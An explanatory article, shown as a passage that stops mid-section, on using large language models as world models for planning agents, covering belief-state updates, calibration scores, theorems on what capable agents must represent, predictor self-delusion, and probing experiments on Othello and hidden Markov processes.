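# Large language models as world models for planning agents: what they represent and how reliable their uncertainty is

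## What it means to use a language model as a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For example, a chess program that works out the position after each legal move has a world model of chess. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward. A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models as world models by giving them a description of a situation and a proposed action, and having them write out what would happen next.

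People also use "world model" more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is applied to video generators, learned simulators and even systems that choose actions without making any explicit prediction. The narrow sense, a model that takes an action and predicts its consequence, is the useful one for planning.

Many language agents, the programs that browse websites, edit code or operate business software, work without a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes them as largely reactive. They choose their next action from what is on the screen, without explicitly predicting what the action will do. That is tolerable when a wrong click wastes a few seconds, but much less so when it deletes a customer's records.

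### The agent loop

When the agent can see everything that matters, its task can be described as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s', and the agent receives a numerical reward. The transition function, P(s' | s, a), is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, and it aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

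*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small example, a five-by-five grid. The state is a pair of coordinates, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a move off the edge has no effect. One square gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With 25 squares and four actions, the transition function covers 100 state-action pairs, and each pair leads to a single next state with probability 1.

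An agent cannot see most of the state of a real environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's digital workspace. The latent state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next whether or not the agent can see them, may include millions of files and the settings and logs of many services. When the agent updates a record, it gets back only an observation, which may be the new record, a success message or an error. The full state could not fit in a prompt, and access rules would often forbid including it.

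An agent in this position needs a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible latent states given everything it has observed so far. Zhu sets out the standard way to keep one up to date, which has two steps. The agent first pushes its old belief b through the transition function to allow for the action it took, and then reweights the result by how well each state explains the new observation o:

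predict: b⁻(s') = Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s), summing over the old states s

update: b(s') is proportional to P(o | s') b⁻(s')

Suppose an agent manages a server that it thinks is equally likely to be healthy or faulty. It restarts the server, which repairs a faulty one 40% of the time and leaves a healthy one healthy. The agent's probability that the server is healthy rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The agent then sends a test request, which a healthy server answers 90% of the time and a faulty one 30%. The probability that the server is healthy and answers is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is faulty and answers is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the server answers, the agent's probability that it is healthy therefore becomes 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%.

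Language models seldom write out this calculation. They usually predict the next observation directly from the history of actions and observations, plus the new action. The correct prediction still depends on the belief state, because it averages over all the latent states that the history leaves possible. The model therefore has to account for that average without writing out its terms.

### How a planner uses the predictions

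An agent with a transition function can compare actions before taking any of them. For each action, it multiplies the probability of every possible next state by the value of reaching it (the immediate reward plus expected future reward) and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. When there are too many states to list, it approximates the sum by averaging the results of many sampled rollouts, which are simulated sequences of actions and predicted outcomes. Planners commonly carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction.

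Language agents mostly use a simplified form of world model. In the pipeline of *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model proposes a ranked list of candidate actions, and a world model predicts the next observation for each. The proposing model then scores each predicted observation in a separate call. If any prediction is unusable, the agent takes the action ranked first in the original list. The procedure uses no probabilities, and one predicted outcome per candidate stands in for the whole distribution. If an action works 90% of the time and wipes a disk the other 10%, a single sample from the true distribution will show the harmless outcome 90% of the time.

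### One network, several jobs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its main training adjusts its parameters so that, given a stretch of text, it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called the base model. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

This procedure has no explicit states or actions, but a record of an agent at work is also a text, in which observations and actions alternate. Zhu points out that a model predicting the next item in this record serves as a policy when that item is an action and as a world model when it is an observation, with the same parameters and training objective in both cases. Zhu also cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions do, and that ordinary training on text does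 not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long horizons. Researchers dispute whether text prediction can yield a world model at all, and there are now theorems on the question.

The grid is the simplest example of the simulator's job. Sasso and colleagues give the model the size of the grid, the rules of movement, the current coordinates and an action, and ask for the next coordinates. From [4, 2], the correct answer for the action "up" is [4, 3]. For "right", it is still [4, 2], because the agent is already at the edge.

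A terminal is closer to what working agents face. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents language models trained specifically to simulate terminals, websites, phones and four other kinds of environment, using more than ten million recorded interactions. A sample exchange in its terminal prompt begins with a git clone command, which copies a code repository to the machine. The terminal first prints a line showing that it is cloning into the folder named in the command. Three seconds later, it shows 32,841 objects received at 8.53 MiB per second. The first line follows from the command. The number of objects depends on the repository, and a model may or may not have learned it in training. The speed depends on the network at that moment, so it can't be determined from the prompt.

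A language model can evaluate outcomes as well as act and simulate. WebDreamer, a web agent covered in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), uses one model both to predict the result of each click and to score how far that result advances the task. If the model is wrong about how a website behaves, the same error can affect the proposed action, the predicted result and the score, and no part of the system can detect it.

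A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. In WorldCoder, another system in that survey, the model writes Python code for the transition function and the reward, and an ordinary interpreter then runs the code without calling the model again. Such a program is called a code world model, and it suits environments whose rules are fixed and can be written as code.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

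People who say that a language model "has a world model" may mean that it encodes facts about the world, that it predicts the effects of actions, or that its probabilities are reliable enough to base decisions on. These claims need different evidence, and none of them guarantees the next.

A model encodes facts about a game if, for example, its internal activity tracks the positions of the pieces or it answers questions about the game correctly. To show that it also predicts the effects of actions, one has to give it an action and compare its prediction with what then happens in the environment. The action is an intervention, written do(a), which means that the agent sets it. This matters because text mostly records actions that people chose for reasons that fit the circumstances, while a planner has to ask about actions that no sensible person would have taken in those circumstances.

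Good predictions of this kind can still lead to bad decisions. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a case from simulated online shopping in which a predicted page can closely match the real one in wording and meaning but omit the one product that determines the right choice. A prediction that matches the real page less closely but includes that product leads to the right action. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) concludes more generally that prediction accuracy and decision quality "serve different goals", and recommends judging what a world model learns by the decisions it improves.

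A world model can improve decisions without having usable probabilities. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) attaches a confidence to each prediction, but uses it only to rank predictions and discard weak ones. This requires a prediction scored 0.9 to be better than one scored 0.6, but not to be correct 90% of the time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) observes that the well-known findings of good calibration in language models concern confidence on individual questions. Keeping an accurate distribution over a hidden state through many actions and observations is a separate problem.

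### Calibration and its scores

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 80% happen 80% of the time. For a language model, the probability may be the one it assigns to tokens or a verbalised confidence, written in words or digits, and these two can differ.

The most common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins and average the gaps between the stated probability p and the observed frequency q in each bin, weighting each gap by the bin's share w of the forecasts: Σ w |p − q|. The best possible score is zero.

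The Brier score works on single forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster minimises the expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Within one bin the expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). From there, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through, the whole score splits into three terms, where ȳ is the overall frequency of the event:

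Brier = Σ w (p − q)² − Σ w (q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, reliability, is squared calibration error. The term after the minus sign, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. The remaining term, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the events. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the basic decomposition to work by Sanders in 1963.

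Expected calibration error does not measure resolution, and *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how much that can matter. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. The table compares three forecasters over an even number of days.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
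| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Foster and Hart compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain, which matches the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot tell rainy days from dry ones. The second gives 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days. It is badly calibrated but has a far better Brier score, and changing its two forecasts to 100% and 0% would make it perfect, whereas no such relabelling would help the first. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about weather. Low calibration error alone is therefore poor evidence that a model understands its environment. It also does not show that the model is useful for planning, because a world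 model that gives every action the same chance of success cannot help a planner choose between them.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains why calibration matters: if forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases that carry the same payoff, the sum of the expected payoffs equals the total that the agent actually receives. In the paper's example, a person loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet without it, so carrying it has the better expected payoff whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. With calibrated forecasts, no other threshold does better. But the forecasts also have to be informative. In the alternating weather above, someone who relies on the 50% forecaster carries the umbrella every day and loses 0.5 a day on average, while someone who relies on the perfect forecaster loses nothing.

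Höltgen's condition concerns the cases that a decision picks out, and an average over all forecasts can hide errors in those cases. For example, if 5% of a model's forecasts assign 95% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, which looks excellent. But an agent that acts only on forecasts above 90% may be acting only on the overconfident ones.

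A good prediction record is also useful only to the extent that past cases resemble future ones. Höltgen proves that most large samples have about the same average error as the population they come from. For example, if the true average error is 0.2, at most 0.4% of samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. This argument applies to future cases only if they come from the same population. Planning makes that assumption doubtful, because a planner searches for the actions with the highest predictions, and those are not a random sample.

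### Chance and ignorance

A forecast of 70% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of information, for example about whether a file exists. In the formalism above, the transition function and the observation noise capture aleatoric uncertainty. The belief state describes epistemic uncertainty about the current state, and any doubt about whether the transition function is right is also epistemic.

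Höltgen doubts that the distinction between chance and missing information is fundamental. He argues that every probability depends on what a predictor takes into account, and cites the device Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used to improve their predictions of roulette in the 1960s. To them, part of what other gamblers called chance was missing information. The distinction is still useful to an agent deciding whether to look before it acts, because looking can reduce its uncertainty about a file but not about the roll of a fair die. Li, Inan and colleagues build their simulator around this difference, so it sends read-only queries to the real workspace before it predicts what an action would do there.

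### A decision that turns on 90%

An action that gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, where p is the probability of success. If doing nothing is worth 0, the action is better than doing nothing only when p is above 90%.

Suppose an action is worth +1 if it succeeds and −9 if it fails. If a world model gives it a 95% chance of success, its estimated value is +0.5, and the agent takes it. If such actions really succeed 80% of the time, each is worth −1.0 on average. Over a hundred of them, the agent would lose 100 on average instead of gaining the predicted 50.

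The same overconfidence would be harmless if the loss were 1 instead of 9. The threshold would then be 50%, and the agent would be right to act at either 95% or 80%. Overconfidence is also harmless when the agent must pick one of several actions with equal stakes, as long as the best action gets the highest probability. It can cause harm when the agent has to compare a probability with a fixed threshold, as it does whenever it can also stop, wait or ask a person.

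A model that is calibrated but lacks resolution causes the opposite failure here. Suppose half of the available actions succeed 99% of the time and the other half 61%. A model that assigns every action the average, 80%, is calibrated, but an agent that relies on it never acts and earns nothing. If the model can tell the two groups apart, the agent can take the actions in the 99% group and earn an average of 0.9 on each.

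When the state is hidden, the agent's prediction of an action's outcome also depends on its belief about the state. Suppose the agent in the server example believes the server is healthy with probability 87.5%, and is considering an update that succeeds 99% of the time on a healthy server and 20% of the time on a faulty one. The chance of success is 0.875 × 0.99 + 0.125 × 0.20, or about 89.1%. The update's expected value is −0.09, so the agent should hold off. If it sends another test request and gets another answer, its belief that the server is healthy rises to 95.5%, assuming that the server's condition has not changed and that requests succeed or fail independently given that condition. The chance of success is then 95.4%, and the update's expected value is +0.54. An agent that had raised its belief to 95% after the first answer would have run the update one request too early, at a small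 expected loss.

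## What theory proves about agents and predictors

A language model learns to predict text, while planning requires predicting the effects of actions. Whether training for one can also teach the other is partly a mathematical question. Several proofs assume an agent that acts well and derive what it must have learned. Others assume a perfect predictor and show how it goes wrong once it begins to act.

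### Does predicting text require tracking the world?

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model could score well on its training objective without learning how actions change the environment. Text describes an environment in some state s, and each description x comes from a distribution P(x | s). The training objective contains only x, not the state or the rule by which an action turns one state into the next.

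Text is also ambiguous. "The server is not responding" can describe a crashed machine, an unplugged cable or a firewall that blocks the request. Because many states can produce the same words, text alone may not be enough to identify the actual state. Alaswad and colleagues doubt that more text would always help.

They present this as a matter of degree. They accept that language models represent some facts about objects and places internally, but point out that the training objective doesn't force those representations to stay consistent or update correctly when something changes. They also built a game called FLUX, with rules written in plain language, and turned the rules into a simulator. Reinforcement-learning agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models that played from text. Only the reinforcement-learning agents had both the exact game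 state and practice at the game, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to next-token training.

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, replies that a language model already fits the definition of a world model. Its states are all possible token sequences, its actions are single tokens, and its transition function appends the chosen token to the sequence. This is correct but doesn't help a planner much, because the function describes how a document grows, while a planner needs to predict how something like a server behaves. Dubois's better point is that tokens are the interface and the model of the world is in the network's internal activity. Experiments on small models can test whether it is there.

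Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that predicting each item in a sequence from the full history minimises expected log-loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. When hidden variables govern the sequence, predicting this way amounts to Bayesian inference about those variables.

The server example from the previous section shows why. Just after the server restarts, the chance that it answers a test request is 72%. An answer raises the probability that it is healthy to 87.5%, so the chance that it answers the next request is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 82.5%. If it does not answer, the probability that it is healthy falls to 25%, and the chance that it answers the next request falls to 45%. A predictor that ignored the first result would have to give 72% in both cases, which would raise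 its average log-loss by about 0.1 bits. The best predictor therefore has to carry forward the information in the belief state, even though it is never given the words "healthy" or "faulty".

This reply assumes an optimal predictor, and an actual model only comes close. If a distinction like this one matters for one token in ten thousand, ignoring it raises the average loss by about 0.00001 bits per token. Training may never remove an error that small, even if a planner's decision depends on it. Prediction also requires only the distinctions that affect later text. If a crashed server and a blocked one lead to the same log lines in every record, predicting the text doesn't require telling them apart. But the two may behave quite differently when a planner tries an action missing from the records.

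*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) turns the reply into a theorem about agents. Earlier results showed that an agent can act optimally by using a belief state, but not that it needs one. In Nayebi's setup, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins 50% of the time, averaged over the two, instead of 80%. Its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%. An agent with low regret on many such bets therefore can't be merging histories of this kind. Nayebi notes that the result applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test.

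An agent's choices in simple bets also reveal very little about its probabilities. The right choice is the same whether the likelier outcome has a 60% or a 95% chance, and Nayebi proves that even perfect play on such bets doesn't, in general, determine the agent's probabilities. They can be recovered if the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, across a range of lotteries with different odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret r, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and 1% regret, that bound is 0.0225, or a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 15 percentage points. An agent can therefore be very good at picking the likelier outcome but unable to tell whether an action meets a 90% probability threshold.

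### Reading a transition function off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a world model from an agent's competence alone. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of sub-goals to complete in order, and the length of the chain is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternative chains, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, on every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

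Suppose an experimenter wants to find out what such an agent has learned about a gripper that picks up a cup 30% of the time, and gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can raise its left arm and then make 50 attempts of which at most k succeed, or raise its right arm and then make 50 attempts of which more than k succeed. Raising an arm commits the agent to that option, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

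The experimenter then repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At k = 14, the chance of at most 14 successes is 45%, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. At k = 15, the chance of at most 15 is 57%, so it raises its left arm. The switch at 15 gives an estimate of about 15/50, or 0.3. The experimenter can estimate the whole transition function by repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome, without ever looking inside the agent.

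An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of n = 101, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening movement takes one. With δ = 0.1, the largest possible error at P = 0.5 is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. At P = 0.01 it is √(0.0198/90), or about 0.015, which is larger than P, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound.

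An event with a 1% chance fails to occur in 50 attempts about 60% of the time, so even a perfect agent would bet on zero successes, as it would if the event were impossible. This limit therefore doesn't come only from a loose bound. At this depth and failure rate, the bound rules out an estimate of zero only when P is above 1/46, or about 2.2%. For the bound to rule out zero for a one-in-a-million transition, the agent would have to keep its failure rate at 10% on goals more than two million sub-goals deep.

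So an agent could meet this standard at running servers without having learned that a certain command wipes the disk once in a thousand uses. If losing the data would do enough harm, that rare transition should determine whether the agent runs the command.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action". It must know which action gives the best chance, but not how good that chance is. It would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Its choices are consistent with any value of any given transition probability, so nobody could recover the transition function from them. The long chains matter because they make the agent compare counts over many attempts, and those counts depend on the size of the probability. Nayebi's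 lotteries serve the same purpose by supplying known probabilities for comparison.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 when agents had trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 when they had trained on 10,000. The method worked on average even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. But each agent had learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model, while the claim that agents trained in other ways must have one still depends on the theorem.

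"Contain" here means only that someone who knows the agent's choices on all these goals can calculate the transition function. This doesn't imply that the agent calculates it or uses it to plan.

### Chance, hidden states and language models

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that may randomise must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flipped a coin on every either-or goal would reveal nothing. The error bound also becomes looser. The table compares the two bounds for goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%.

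| True probability | Error bound, no randomising (Richens and colleagues) | Error bound, randomising allowed (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two alternative chains are enough to recover the transition function from an agent that doesn't randomise, so the agent doesn't need to be nearly as general.

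The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. After its opening move, the agent can wander at random until it happens to pass through the right state often enough, and it may succeed without ever finding out. Only the opening move has to be right, and choosing it requires the transition probability. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because an agent in a world where every state looks the same can then perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the transitions.

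This explains an apparent conflict with Nayebi, whose bets are about observations. Nayebi finds that low regret in a partly hidden environment requires belief-like memory but doesn't in general determine the hidden transition function. Which theorem better fits a working agent depends on what the agent's training rewards. Cifuentes's fits better if the agent is rewarded when a database really contains the right record, and Nayebi's if it is rewarded when the screen shows a success message.

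These theorems about agents don't apply to a base language model, because it has no goals and no success rate. A post-trained model that takes instructions and acts on them is a better candidate, but it is doubtful whether it meets three of the conditions.

The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes require a minimum success rate on every goal in a specific family, but a benchmark gives only an average over the tasks its designers chose. Nayebi's version for fully visible environments comes closer to what benchmarks measure because it requires only low average regret, though it bounds only the average error.

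The proofs also assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state and try again, which it can't do after deleting the only copy of a file. They further assume that transition probabilities stay fixed, but websites and software change.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) starts from a weaker premise, that an agent does well on a limited set of intended outcomes. It shows that such an agent's policy encodes a partial world model, covering the actions that serve those outcomes. This is probably a more realistic picture of a language agent. The agent's world model would then be least complete for actions outside its usual work, and a planner that searches widely will consider many of those.

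The theorems recover a transition function from an agent's choices, whereas the systems in the previous section prompt a language model to write out what would happen next. The proofs also don't guarantee that these written predictions match the transition function implied by the model's choices. A model could act well in a terminal and still write inaccurate predictions of its output.

### The prize and the frog

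A perfect predictor can mislead an agent that uses it to act. Ortega and colleagues show this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once it sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

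P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model then predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1, adds that choice to the record and predicts what comes next. The record looks the same as before, so the calculation gives the same result, and the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It would have done the same with box 2. The model has treated its own random choice as evidence about where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

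The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model picked the box without knowing θ, so the choice is no evidence about θ, and the expert's habits drop out of the formula:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model has a perfect Brier score of 0 on the expert's records. On its own actions it scores 0.5, twice as bad as always predicting 50%. If the prize is worth +1 and the frog −9, the model predicts a gain of 1 but loses 4 on average. Its predictions are all correct on the recorded data, so no test on that data would reveal the problem.

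This overconfidence doesn't require a perfect expert. If the expert found the prize 80% of the time, the model would assign an 80% probability to its own success but would still succeed only half the time.

With repeated choices, the error can outweigh the evidence from outcomes. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls an arm and gets nothing. It should treat the pull as an intervention, which lowers its probability that this is the best arm from 20% to 7.7%. If it instead conditions on the pull as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert's choice would be stronger evidence than the failure. In three sample runs of twenty pulls each, the model that conditioned on its own actions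 settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated them as interventions moved towards the best arm every time.

The same thing can happen when a planner proposes the action and the model only predicts the result. Suppose the records come from engineers who could see a status light and updated only healthy servers, succeeding 99% of the time. If an agent can't see the light and its evidence makes the server 87.5% likely to be healthy, an update has an 89.1% chance of success, just below the 90% threshold from the previous section. A model trained on the records would predict 99%, because every server the engineers updated was healthy, so the agent would go ahead with the update when it should hold off.

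The problem vanishes when the model has all the information that guided the recorded actions. If the records include the prize's location, for example, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem also vanishes if whoever produced the records had no hidden information, because their choices then reveal nothing extra. It becomes small when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts, as a long and detailed error log might. More records of the same kind don't help, since the same hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done. This works, but the expert must be available during training and able to see what the agent can't.

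### Agents built from predictors

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses "Maxwell" when answering a question about a research paper whose author it can't identify. Once the name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell were the author and repeats the mistake with more confidence, because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was.

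The same paper describes a related failure that involves future actions. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked to act like a winner. Random players win half the games they start with a heart but only a quarter of those they start with a diamond, because they usually choose a heart later. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Its first choice reflects later mistakes that random players make but it would not. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win for certain.

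Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It also affects rollouts. If a model fills in the later actions of a simulated plan by predicting what people typically do, the plan's estimated value will reflect typical competence rather than the agent's own, and plans that need several good moves in a row will look worse than they are.

Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects this. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite environment with a visible state and a fixed time limit, if the original model gives every action some probability.

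The experiments used very small models. In one, a model learned from experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model assigned a high probability to its own guesses opening the lock. After it was retrained on its own attempts, with failures labeled, a measure of the gap between its predicted and actual chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The gap shrank mainly because the model predicted a lower chance of success, since its accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

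In the other experiment, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it played first against an opponent who moved at random. The measure of incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second. This is consistent with the proof, which establishes coherence only in the limit, and it shows that a model can play better without becoming coherent.

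Post-training often uses the model's own outputs, so it may reduce both problems in large language models. Douglas and colleagues did not test this, and their analysis of delusion covers only a single hidden fact. The benefit also depends on the retraining data. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text without checking whether the text is right will only reinforce its delusions. The padlock model improved because its new training data recorded which attempts had failed.

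## Experiments on small models trained on worlds with known rules

It is hard to check whether a language model has tracked the state of the world behind a web page or a news story, because nobody can write that state down in full. Researchers therefore use small worlds with known rules, such as a board game, a street map or a set of planetary orbits. They generate sequences from one of these worlds and train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next item. Because they know the true state at every step, they can compare it with what the network has learned.

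### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

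Researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact from those numbers, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more powerful nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at best. On an untrained network, both kinds got more than 25% wrong.

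The linear probe did badly because it classified discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researchers described the state differently from the way the network encodes it.

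A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by altering the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, then comparing the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so memorised positions don't explain the result. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, adding a vector to the activations at each layer.

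The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Each empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so the network may be able to predict late-game moves without computing the complete board first. Editing the board representation still changed those predictions, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once.

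### Reading beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so a player who has seen them all has no uncertainty about it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied hidden Markov processes, where an unseen state changes randomly and produces a symbol at each step.

One of their examples is a sequence that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer knows this rule but not where in the cycle the sequence began. The table gives the correct beliefs after three short histories.

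| Digits seen | Belief about what comes next in the cycle | Chance the next digit is 0 | Chance the following digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The 0, the 1 or the random digit, one third each | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | The 0 or the 1, one half each | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | The random digit, for certain | 50% | 100% |

The belief states differ, but the prediction for the next digit is the same in all three cases. A transformer can look back over the whole sequence at every step, so it could in principle ignore these differences until they affected the next digit.

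The networks that Shai and colleagues trained did encode such differences. A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For one process, the correct beliefs form an intricate fractal, and a linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences and refitted the map, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone couldn't have produced the fractal.

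A second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction. The researchers measured the distances between belief states as the network represented them. The true distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The network represented the full set of beliefs across several layers, not in the final layer alone.

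These results support the previous section's argument that learning to predict well can lead a network to represent a belief state. They don't concern the effects of actions, because nobody intervenes in these processes.

### Same state, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a test that does not require access to a network's activations. It applies to deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, they must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that at least one continuation must be legal after one history and illegal after the other.

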